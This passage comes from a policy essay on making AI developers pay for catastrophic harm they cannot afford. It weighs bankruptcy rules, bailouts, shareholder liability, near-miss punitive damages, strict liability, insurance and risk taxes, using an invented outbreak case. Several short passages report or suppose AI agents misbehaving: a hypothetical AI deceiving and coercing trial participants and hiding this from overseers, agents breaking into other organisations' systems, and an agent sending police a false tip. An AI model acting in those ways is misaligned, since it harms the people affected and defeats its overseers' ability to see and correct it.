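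| 3 | Ordinary unsecured creditors | Injured people, bereaved families, cloud suppliers, bondholders |
| 4 | Holders of claims for fines and punitive damages | The attorney general |
| 5 | Shareholders | Founders, employees, investment funds |

Under Chapter 7, a fine ranks behind victims' compensation unless it covers an actual financial loss. This matters a great deal when the fine is large. Suppose courts in the invented case award victims $300 billion and the state imposes a $2 trillion fine, but only $60 billion is available to pay both. If the two ranked equally, the state would take about $52 billion and leave victims with less than $8 billion. Under Chapter 7, victims receive all $60 billion, or 20 cents on the dollar, and the state receives nothing.

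Most large companies try to reorganise under Chapter 11 instead and keep operating. It is less clear there whether victims are paid before the fine. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court could not rank a tax penalty below other unsecured claims merely because it was a penalty. Victims do have some protection, because any who vote against the reorganisation plan must still receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation. A drafter can remove the doubt by specifying in the statute that victims are paid before the fine in both kinds of bankruptcy.

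Victims also compete with suppliers for a bankrupt company's money. The company can abandon a contract for computing capacity, but the supplier can then claim its losses as an ordinary creditor, minus what it can earn from other customers. If suppliers claimed $100 billion against the same $60 billion, victims with $300 billion in awards would receive $45 billion. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts could owe its suppliers far more than $100 billion.

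A company can leave less money for victims by borrowing against its assets and spending the loan, because the lender collects first. Legislators could rank victims ahead of secured lenders, who would then charge dangerous companies more for loans or require them to take precautions. OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), so such borrowing is a small problem there for now.

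A bigger problem is that an AI company may have little to sell. OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million a quarter, and Anthropic's was $482 million in the first half of 2026, because both mostly rent their computers. Much of their value lies in models, customers and staff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that such intangible assets are often hard to sell once a company defaults. Staff can leave at once, since California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for a competitor after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

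A buyer might pay a great deal for a leading model in ordinary times. After an outbreak, the buyer would worry that the model was dangerous, that a regulator would ban it, or that a competitor would soon release a better one.

This could change as developers buy more equipment. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun planning data centres in which it owns the chips. Chips would at least give creditors something to sell, though their price would fall if several AI companies failed at the same time.

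### Expecting a government rescue

Governments sometimes pay for a disaster because letting the company fail would do too much damage. If managers expect this, they have less reason to prevent the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this problem "charity hazard". It suggests the problem could arise in AI if a catastrophe were large enough to demand an emergency response and the government considered the industry vital to the economy or national security.

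Besides a bailout, the state might rescue a company by containing the damage with its own emergency services, compensating victims out of taxes, or offering the company cheap loans and generous contracts. Paying victims directly does little to weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm if the shareholders still lose everything, but saving the shareholders weakens it much more.

The effect of an expected rescue depends on the company's size. If the $300 billion developer in the invented case thought there was an even chance that the government would pay its $60 billion liability, its saving from the precaution would fall from $22.5 million a year to about $11 million, but it would not have bought the precaution anyway. At the $1.5 trillion company, an even chance that the government would save the shareholders would cut their benefit from about $560 million to $280 million, and the precaution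 would no longer pay for itself. A company this valuable has reason to fear bankruptcy, but it may also be important enough to expect a rescue.

The paper notes that a disaster could instead provoke a public backlash, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did in 1979, and that a backlash makes a bailout less likely. A government could reduce the uncertainty by passing a law in advance that any rescue money goes to victims or essential services and that shareholders lose their stakes first. But managers might doubt that a future government would keep its word, especially if the company supplied the armed forces.

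### PG&E, BP and TEPCO

Three earlier disasters show how differently these rules can work out. They involved a power line, an oil well and a nuclear plant.

| | Camp Fire, 2018 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | PG&E | BP | TEPCO |
| Harm | 84 deaths in the guilty plea; about $16.5 billion in losses | 11 deaths; 3.19 million barrels of oil spilled, by a court's finding | More than 150,000 people evacuated; about $165 billion in costs |
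| Fine | $3.48 million | $5.5 billion civil penalty and $1.26 billion criminal fine | None for the accident |
| Compensation | Part of a $13.5 billion settlement for several fires | Most of BP's total bill of about $65 billion, along with clean-up | About $65 billion, by the government's estimate |
| Time taken | Settlement fund still about 30% short after nearly eight years | Claims fund within months; main government settlement after six years | First payments within weeks; still paying after more than a decade |
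| What became of the company | Left bankruptcy after 17 months | Sold assets and survived | Came under state control |

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after the Camp Fire. The victims had to negotiate alongside insurers and bondholders, and they agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement, half of it in PG&E shares. When the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, those shares were worth about a third less than the promised $6.75 billion. Victims trying to rebuild their homes had to wait for the price to recover. Existing shareholders kept their shares, though the newly issued shares reduced their portion of the company.

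California helped PG&E survive. In 2019 the state set up a $21 billion fund to cover damage from future wildfires that utilities cause, and PG&E could join only if it settled its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020. Electricity customers pay for half of the fund. The company supplied millions of people who could not easily buy power elsewhere, so closing it was hardly practical.

BP was rich enough to pay without going bankrupt. Eight weeks after the explosion, it agreed under pressure from President Obama to set aside $20 billion for claims. US law would have capped some of its liability at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent, but BP waived the cap. It later sold about $38 billion of assets, which it could do because other companies wanted its oil fields.

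The fine for Deepwater Horizon also rose with the harm. The Clean Water Act set a maximum penalty for each barrel spilled, and a finding of gross negligence raised it from $1,100 to $4,300. For 3.19 million barrels, BP faced a civil penalty of up to $13.7 billion, and it settled for $5.5 billion. PG&E's fine was limited to $10,000 for each count of manslaughter. BP's civil penalty was nearly 1,600 times as large as PG&E's fine because it was based on the number of barrels spilled, and the difference had little to do with the number of deaths.

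TEPCO's liability for the Fukushima accident was unlimited, but it owed far more than it had. A 1961 Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable without any limit, but required them to have only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security for each site. In December 2023 the government estimated the cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, almost 200 times as much.

The Japanese government therefore lent TEPCO the money through a new public body and took control of the company in 2012 in return for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and other nuclear operators are repaying the loans over decades, partly out of what customers pay for electricity. The arrangement compensated victims faster than a long bankruptcy might have, and TEPCO kept supplying electricity. Its shareholders lost most of their money, but not all of it.

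In all three cases, victims depended much more on the company's wealth and the government's help than on the fine. Those owed money by a company with valuable physical assets or captive customers could wait for it to earn more. A frontier developer might have neither. Its business customers could switch to a competitor's model within days, and a regulator might order the developer to withdraw its own model.

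Investigators could also trace each disaster to its source, and the damage from each was concentrated in one region. A criminal could start an AI-assisted outbreak without anyone being able to prove they had used the model, and the victims could live in dozens of countries with different laws. The hypothetical outbreak would also cost about 12 times as much as Fukushima. BP paid and carried on, but it would be unwise to infer that a large AI company could do the same.

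### Making parents and shareholders pay

When a developer cannot pay, the law could make its owners pay instead. Shavell notes that this reduces risk if the owners have money at stake and can control the company. A parent company often meets both conditions because it appoints the subsidiary's directors and may provide most of the subsidiary's funding.

US courts usually protect a parent company from liability for its subsidiary's actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about pollution at a chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. It is liable if it misused the corporate form to commit a wrong, or if it ran the polluting plant itself. Courts rarely apply the first exception, known as piercing the corporate veil.

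A statute could go further and make the parent liable for any fine or damages that the developer fails to pay. Similarly, under European competition law, the European Commission can fine a parent for its subsidiary's cartel, and it presumes that a parent holding all the shares had decisive influence over the subsidiary. Such a rule would be useful for AI developers inside groups like Alphabet and SpaceX, but not for independent developers. A group could also respond by moving its riskiest work to a company in which it held only a minority stake, so the statute would need to define control by more than shareholding, for instance by including the right to appoint directors or to use the model.

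Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed making ordinary shareholders liable too. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the damages the company couldn't pay, whether or not the other shareholders paid. This limit matters for the stock market because, if each shareholder could owe the entire debt, rich investors would have more to lose from owning a share than poor ones, and the two groups would value it differently.

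The proposal also has to stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling as soon as they hear of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owns shares when victims file claims, or when managers learn that claims are very likely, if that happens first.

In the invented case, the developer pays $60 billion of the $2 trillion and shareholders owe the remaining $1.94 trillion. Someone with $1,000 of shares before the outbreak would lose the shares and owe about $6,500, though the yearly chance of having to pay is only 1 in 2,000. If the money could be collected, the proposal would work well as a deterrent, because the precaution would save the company and its shareholders $750 million a year on average and shareholders would want managers to spend the $500 million.

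The money would be hard to collect because courts would have to pursue millions of people, many of them abroad or invested through pension funds. In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, Grundfest (1992) argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts could not reach. In the invented case, the precaution would no longer pay for itself if courts could collect less than about two-thirds of what shareholders owed. Legislators could limit the rule to large shareholders, who are easier to find and have more influence, but investors could then keep their holdings just below the threshold.

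Voting power may also differ from financial ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held through a company of its founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. A rule based on each person's financial stake would assign no liability to that share. The founders would pay only for their other shares, and public investors would pay for theirs despite having little voting power. For a company like this, the statute could divide liability by voting power as well as financial stake.

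### Fines paid in shares

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick*, suggested that a convicted company pay its fine in new shares instead of cash. The shares would go to a public fund for crime victims, which could sell them, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. Coffee saw this as a way out of what he called the deterrence trap, in which a fine large enough to deter exceeds the cash a company can pay. The company also would not have to cut jobs or raise prices to find the money.

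Suppose the developer in the invented case has a billion shares worth $300 each, or $300 billion in total. The next table shows how many new shares it would have to issue for different fines. The last column assumes the company later loses 90% of its value while the state still holds its shares. TEPCO's share price fell by about that much in the three months after the Fukushima accident.

| Fine | State's part of the company | New shares | Value after a 90% fall |
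|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.33% | 3.3 million | $0.1 billion |
| $3 billion | 1% | 10.1 million | $0.3 billion |
| $60 billion | 20% | 250 million | $6 billion |
| $150 billion | 50% | 1 billion | $15 billion |

Paying in shares works well for a conduct-based fine. The developer could pay $3 billion for a year's omission by giving up 1% of the company, without spending cash it needs for computers or safety. At Anthropic's (2026) listing price of $83, a $3 billion fine would take about 36 million shares, compared with the 980 million in its public offering.

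A harm-based fine would not work even if the company could pay it in shares. If the state took the whole $300 billion company, it would recover only 15% of the $2 trillion harm. If the owners had an even chance of escaping the fine, taking the precaution would save them about $112 million a year on average, far less than the precaution costs.

After the outbreak, the state would receive far less than $300 billion. Investors value a share by the profits they expect the company to keep after paying its debts. Customers might leave, regulators might withdraw the model, and victims' claims would be paid before shareholders received anything. If courts awarded victims $300 billion and only $60 billion could be collected, nothing would be left for shareholders, so even a fine of 100% of the shares could be worth nothing. Paying the victims in shares would not solve this, because they would be exchanging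 a claim that ranks ahead of shareholders for one that ranks last.

Coffee also expected new shares to discipline managers, because a large block could help an outsider take over the company. That threat would be weak at Anthropic, because the founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the vote on most matters no matter how many ordinary shares the company issues, and a separate trust elects most of the board. The fine would also spare employees less than Coffee hoped. Many AI company employees are paid partly in shares, so they would bear some of the loss even if they had nothing to do with the violation.

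A regulator that kept the shares would have a conflict of interest, because it would profit when the developer's share price rose and might hesitate to order a costly safety measure. The statute should therefore give the shares to an independent fund and require the fund to sell them soon after the fine, while the company is still worth something.

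## Making companies pay before a catastrophe

The developer in the invented case could not pay for the outbreak afterwards, but while it is solvent and earning $20 billion a year, it could pay for the $2 billion of harm it can be expected to cause each year. Several proposals would collect some or all of that sum in advance, through insurance premiums, deposits, taxes or lawsuits over smaller accidents. They differ in how much they would collect and who has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

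### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Weil (2024) proposed that courts award punitive damages after near misses, which are incidents that did little damage but could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would pay these damages for the larger risk it had taken, in addition to compensating the victims as usual. It could afford to pay because no catastrophe had bankrupted it.

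Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example in which an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, and the developer owes them $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which the developer pays to the 100 participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

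In an AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil added that if a system is likely to cause several near misses, courts should divide the expected harm among them. He said courts should also charge more for an accident if preventing it would also make a catastrophe less likely. The jury would estimate only the risk that the developer should have foreseen when it released the system, not the chance that AI in general destroys humanity.

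The charge covers only harm too large for anyone to pay for. Weil's paper set that threshold at $1 trillion, but Weil suggested in the interview starting lower and raising it for a developer that proves it can buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay punitive damages only for the risk of harm above $100 billion.

Suppose the model in the invented case also causes a near miss with $10 million of damage every ten years, and investigators always trace it to the developer. The outbreak happens once in 1,000 years on average, so there are 100 near misses for each catastrophe:

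punitive damages per near miss = harm of the catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe = $2 trillion ÷ 100 = $20 billion

This amount is 2,000 times the damage the near miss caused, but the developer could pay it. On average, the developer would pay $2 billion a year, equal to the expected harm.

If near misses happen only once in fifty years, courts must award $100 billion in punitive damages for each one, which is more than anyone could collect. The table shows what happens as near misses become rarer. It assumes that the precaution prevents three-quarters of both near misses and outbreaks, and that courts can collect at most $60 billion each time. All the figures are invented.

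| One near miss every | Punitive damages for each | Amount collected | Average payment per year | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50 years | $100 billion | $60 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 90 years | $180 billion | $60 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 200 years | $400 billion | $60 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.23 billion |

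The precaution costs $500 million a year, so the proposal would still deter the developer from skipping it if near misses came once every fifty years, even though courts could not collect the full award. It would no longer deter the developer if near misses came less often than about once every 90 years. Under ordinary liability for the outbreak, the precaution would save this developer only $22.5 million a year.

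### Objections to charging for near misses

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. The Supreme Court's single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a bigger obstacle. With $10 million in compensatory damages, it would limit punitive damages to about $90 million per near miss. That averages $9 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of the precaution.

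Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that the proposal serves the accepted purpose of punitive damages, to deter conduct that compensation alone would not. State courts or legislatures could also drop the requirement of malice, but they cannot override a limit that the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that damages based on a catastrophe that has not happened would be unprecedented and might violate due process.

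A legislature might avoid the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages by having the state fine the developer after a near miss. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply instead. A fine would also avoid giving a few victims a windfall. If 100 people shared the $20 billion in the invented case, each would receive $200 million for a $100,000 loss. To reduce the windfall, Weil instead proposes diverting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

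Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the risk well, and expects their awards to vary so widely that developers might gain more by hiring better lawyers than by improving safety. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, stated or not. A regulator must make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. Weil thinks errors by individual juries are acceptable as long as juries are not biased in one direction.

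That condition can fail even if juries are as likely to overestimate the chance of an outbreak as to underestimate it. Suppose half the juries in the invented case estimate the chance ten times too high and award $200 billion, while the other half estimate it ten times too low and award $2 billion. The developer can pay only $60 billion of the larger award, so it pays $31 billion on average, about one and a half times the correct $20 billion. A statute could reduce such errors by having an expert panel publish estimates for each kind of model. Juries would use those estimates unless one side proved them wrong.

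*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) acknowledges that the proposal cannot address dangers that give no warning. A developer that expects no near misses before a catastrophe also expects no punitive damages. This is a serious weakness for biological weapons. If police arrest someone who has used a model to design a virus but has not yet made it, nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, even though the danger may have been enormous.

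Cyber incidents provide more warnings, though the damage can still be too small for a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) describes the known data loss as fairly benign because the data were answers to a test of hacking skill. Porcaro cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for one of the break-ins, at the AI company Hugging Face. The invented case may be optimistic in assuming that investigators trace every near miss.

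A developer could also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on a filter that stops clumsy criminals but not skilled ones. Near misses fall from one every ten years to one every forty, but the chance of the outbreak stays the same. If juries continue to award $20 billion for each near miss, the filter saves the developer $1.5 billion a year in damages. That is as much as the real precaution saves, at a fifth of the cost.

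If juries notice that the danger has not changed, they should raise the award to $80 billion, because there are now only 25 near misses per catastrophe. Courts could collect only $60 billion, so the developer would still save $500 million a year by installing the filter. But the real precaution would then be the better choice, since it saves $1.5 billion and costs $500 million. Weil's second refinement has a similar effect, because accidents that a developer can prevent without making a catastrophe less likely would carry smaller punitive damages. This refinement works only if the jury learns why the accidents stopped, so developers would have to record what each safeguard blocked.

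Other risks are hard to address through lawsuits. If one developer publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, and another then rushes out an unsafe model, Weil thinks the first developer's contribution is too remote for liability. Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws. Victims could still sue in their own countries, but would struggle to collect if the developer kept few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

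### Strict liability

Punitive damages for near misses add little if victims cannot win the underlying lawsuit. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares strict liability for AI to the rule for tigers, whose owners are responsible for anyone the animal hurts.

The idea gained support in the autumn of 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither did much damage, but the authorities learned of them only months later. The White House then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm.

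Prominent supporters of liability want different things from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, but that law has large gaps. The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

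Others want Congress to change the law. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, proposed a weaker bill with Senator Chris Murphy. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, so victims would still have to prove fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further than that bill. It would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), and Stanciuc says it would apply even to a developer that had taken reasonable care.

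The most detailed version is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. The bill would hold a frontier developer strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
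- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

It counts harm from one event or over any 12 months, so it would cover a series of smaller cyberattacks that SB 53 might miss, provided they damaged property. An attack on a payments system could qualify as a disruption of infrastructure even if it destroyed no property. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to its customers.

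The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Weil adds that strict liability rewards developers for inventing better safeguards and is easier for courts to apply, because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

Weil responds to the objection that strict liability would hold back useful AI by arguing that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the benefits. If a project's benefits go mostly to the public, the state can subsidise it directly instead of excusing the developer from paying for harm. This argument depends on courts calculating damages correctly.

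Proving causation remains difficult. Victims of the hypothetical outbreak would have to show that the attacker used this developer's model and that it made a difference. The developer would argue that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few legal precedents for dividing responsibility between a model's developer and its users. Weil (2024) suggests that courts take a broad view of which harms a developer could have foreseen. A statute could also tell courts to presume causation if the attacker had extensively discussed the weapon with the model, unless the developer's records showed that the model's answers had not helped.

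Strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing model weights for anyone to download. A developer can block users of its own service, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied or stop them from removing the safeguards. The institute's bill would make the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from such copies for five years after release. That would deter some useful releases, since researchers and small companies depend on downloadable models. Exempting these models is still hard to justify, because the inability to withdraw a dangerous one is part of the risk. A foreign developer with no US assets could ignore the law, so US developers would bear most of the cost.

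Marcus (2026) supports liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The invented case supports this objection. Its developer could pay for only 3% of the harm, so strict liability alone does little to deter it.

One earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, takes insolvency into account. It would let a business that used an AI system ask a court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Victims of a bankrupt developer could therefore still sue the business that used its system. But few such businesses could pay for a catastrophe either.

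### Compulsory insurance

Weil would have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. The developer would start paying for the risk on the day of release, and an insurance company would risk its own money on its judgment of whether the model was safe.

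In the invented case, suppose an insurer could cover all $2 trillion. Since the developer has an even chance of escaping liability, the fair premium before administrative costs and profit would be:

without the precaution: 1/1,000 × ½ × $2 trillion = $1 billion a year

with the precaution: 1/4,000 × ½ × $2 trillion = $250 million a year

Taking the precaution would save $750 million in premiums, so the developer would buy it.

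No insurer offers close to that much cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the commercial limit at roughly $20 billion, while Weil said in the 2024 interview that policies top out around $10 billion. The fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $10 million a year, and the precaution would reduce it by $7.5 million. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take the precaution, but it has little reason to insist on a $500 million measure that would save it $7.5 million in expected claims. It would push for cheaper measures, such as better records or an outside test of the model.

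Insurance can make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the insured company, charging riskier companies more, inspecting them and refusing claims after gross negligence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, argues that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. According to the paper, insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that strike outsiders, where a company's own customers put little pressure on it.

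Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Developers could not satisfy it with a pure captive, an insurer that a business owns and that covers only that business, because the risk would stay within the group. The law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

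A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other. If one caused a disaster, the others would help pay, so they would want it to meet high standards. With only a few customers, the insurer could get to know each one well. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because competitors would benefit too. Since it would have no rivals, it would not have to underprice the risk to win business.

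Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in their 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance. According to Trout's summary, sceptics of regulation by insurance say that insurers have charged too little to gain customers and have failed to coordinate with each other. They also say that some insurers have encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information to avoid liability, without making them safer. Cyber insurers also have to price a risk that changes as attackers invent new methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. AI insurers would have the same problem with even less data.

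A single mutual would solve the problem of price competition, but it would still lack data on catastrophes that have never happened. It would also be owned by the developers it was supposed to discipline, who might all prefer low premiums and lenient inspections. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving the regulator seats on the board and the right to see inspection reports.

A mutual could not cover the invented outbreak either. If five developers of the same size pledged everything anyone could collect from them, they would raise $300 billion, or 15% of the harm. The precaution would cut the fair premium for that much cover by about $112 million a year, still far less than the precaution costs. Compulsory insurance would get more money to victims and encourage cheap safety measures, but this developer would need more than a lower premium to justify an expensive one.

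### The Price-Anderson Act

US nuclear plants already have a shared insurance system. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors because a serious accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only part of the damage. The Act requires operators to arrange a fixed amount of cover and limits their liability to that amount.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount since 2024 |
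|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all large US reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

The cap is therefore about $16 billion. Operators pay the second layer in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so victims of a large accident might wait years for some of the money. No accident has yet required the second layer, and even Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers only about $71 million.

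The second layer collects nothing in advance. It works because the operators of undamaged plants would still have income after one plant failed. AI developers might not, because governments could respond to an AI-assisted outbreak by restricting every similar model, and all the developers could lose revenue just when they had to pay.

The Act simplifies compensation in other ways. The cover protects anyone who might be liable, including the reactor's designer and suppliers, so victims need not work out whom to sue. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators must give up several legal defences, which makes them strictly liable in practice. An AI law could adopt both rules without the cap.

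Weil criticises the cap because the public bears any damage above it. Weil thinks this may be acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know which rules make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of much more capable AI systems, so their developers need a financial reason to keep looking for dangers. Weil concludes that the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

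If an AI law copied the nuclear amounts, the developer in the invented case and its insurer would together pay at most $666 million for the developer's own disaster. The precaution would reduce their expected payments by only $250,000 a year, compared with $22.5 million for the developer under ordinary liability. The entire $16 billion would cover less than 1% of the harm. A legislature that wants shared insurance for AI should therefore use it to guarantee victims a minimum payment and leave the developer liable for the rest.

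But a cap can be lawful. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson limit, then $560 million, partly because victims received a more certain remedy in exchange. AI companies might ask for a similar bargain.

### Bonds, taxes and state insurance

A bond is a deposit that a company forfeits if it causes harm or breaks a rule. Coal companies in the United States must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. For an AI developer, a bond would keep that money available after a disaster, even if the company had borrowed heavily or lost its customers. The law should require cash or government securities held by an independent trustee. Some states let large coal companies promise to pay instead of depositing money, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

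A bond does not increase what a company can lose, so it does little to solve the judgment-proof problem. If the invented developer deposited $60 billion, it would still save only $22.5 million a year by taking the precaution. If it could lose the bond only after an outbreak, the bond would have to be $1.33 trillion to deter it from skipping the precaution. If locking up money cost the developer 3% a year (another invented figure), a $60 billion bond would cost it $1.8 billion a year whether or not it took the precaution. A $3 billion bond would cost $90 million a year and guarantee payment of the conduct-based fine, which is probably a better use of a bond.

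A risk tax would charge the developer each year for the expected harm. The hypothetical developer would owe $2 billion a year without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it, so taking the precaution would cut its tax by $1.5 billion. Nobody would have to trace an outbreak to the developer or wait for a near miss. But the tax rewards precautions only if it falls when the developer becomes safer. A tax based only on revenue or computing power would discourage large models without giving developers that incentive.

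Weil thinks such a tax would be hard to set. Economists can estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide and tax it at that amount, but nobody has a comparable figure for releasing an AI model. In the invented case, the tax would still make the precaution worthwhile if the regulator estimated the risk at only a third of its true level. If the estimate were ten times too low, the precaution would save the developer only $150 million a year, and the developer would not take it. If the estimate were ten times too high, the tax would use up all of the developer's revenue unless it took the precaution.

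The state could instead sell developers insurance against catastrophes that private insurers will not cover. Trout proposed this in 2024, arguing that governments already act as insurers of last resort and might as well charge for it. Developers would have to pay the state a fee for each large training run, and the state would compensate victims after a disaster. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent has taken the opposite position, that government will not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories.

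A government agency would estimate the damage from different disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. Paying experts for accurate forecasts would not work well, because most of the disasters will never happen. Trout would instead use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert then earns the most by answering honestly, if enough of the others do too.

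Developers have an incentive to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, ensure that most respondents were independent, and impose heavy fines for collusion. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if every expert answers honestly, the group can still be wrong, particularly about an event that none of them has seen.

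The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the state would add more to those with many contributors. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $4 million in total if one developer gave $4 million, but $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each. This favours research that several developers would find useful but none would pay for alone.

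Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government protection, because the fees depended on a reactor's maximum power and gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Trout's own scheme could have the same flaw, because it would base the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same adjusted amount would pay the same fee even if only one had taken the precaution, unless the survey covered it separately.

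The table compares the measures in the invented case. The insurance figures leave out administrative costs and profit. The last two rows assume that the state estimates the risk correctly and charges a safer developer less.

| Measure | What it collects | Yearly saving from the precaution | Who estimates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages, with a near miss every ten years | $20 billion per near miss | $1.5 billion | Juries |
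| Commercial insurance for $20 billion | $10 million a year | $7.5 million | Insurers |
| Shared insurance with the nuclear amounts and cap | About $16 billion after a disaster, mostly from other companies | $0.25 million | Insurers, for the first layer only |
| Bond of $60 billion | A deposit that the developer gets back if nothing happens | $22.5 million | Nobody, if the law fixes the amount |
| Risk tax | $2 billion a year | $1.5 billion | A regulator |
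| State insurance | $2 billion a year | $1.5 billion | Surveyed experts |

Only punitive damages for near misses, the risk tax and state insurance would lead this developer to spend $500 million on the precaution. All three require someone to estimate a very small probability. Punitive damages also depend on frequent near misses and a change in constitutional law, so a yearly charge is more dependable. Unlike a tax, state insurance would commit the state to compensating victims, though a $2 trillion claim would strain even a national budget.

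A regulator that does not trust any estimate of the probability can instead base the charge on the cost of the precaution. It could charge every developer without the precaution slightly more than $500 million a year, and the others nothing. This would work like a conduct-based fine, as long as inspectors could check which developers had the precaution.

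## Restricting a company and holding its executives liable

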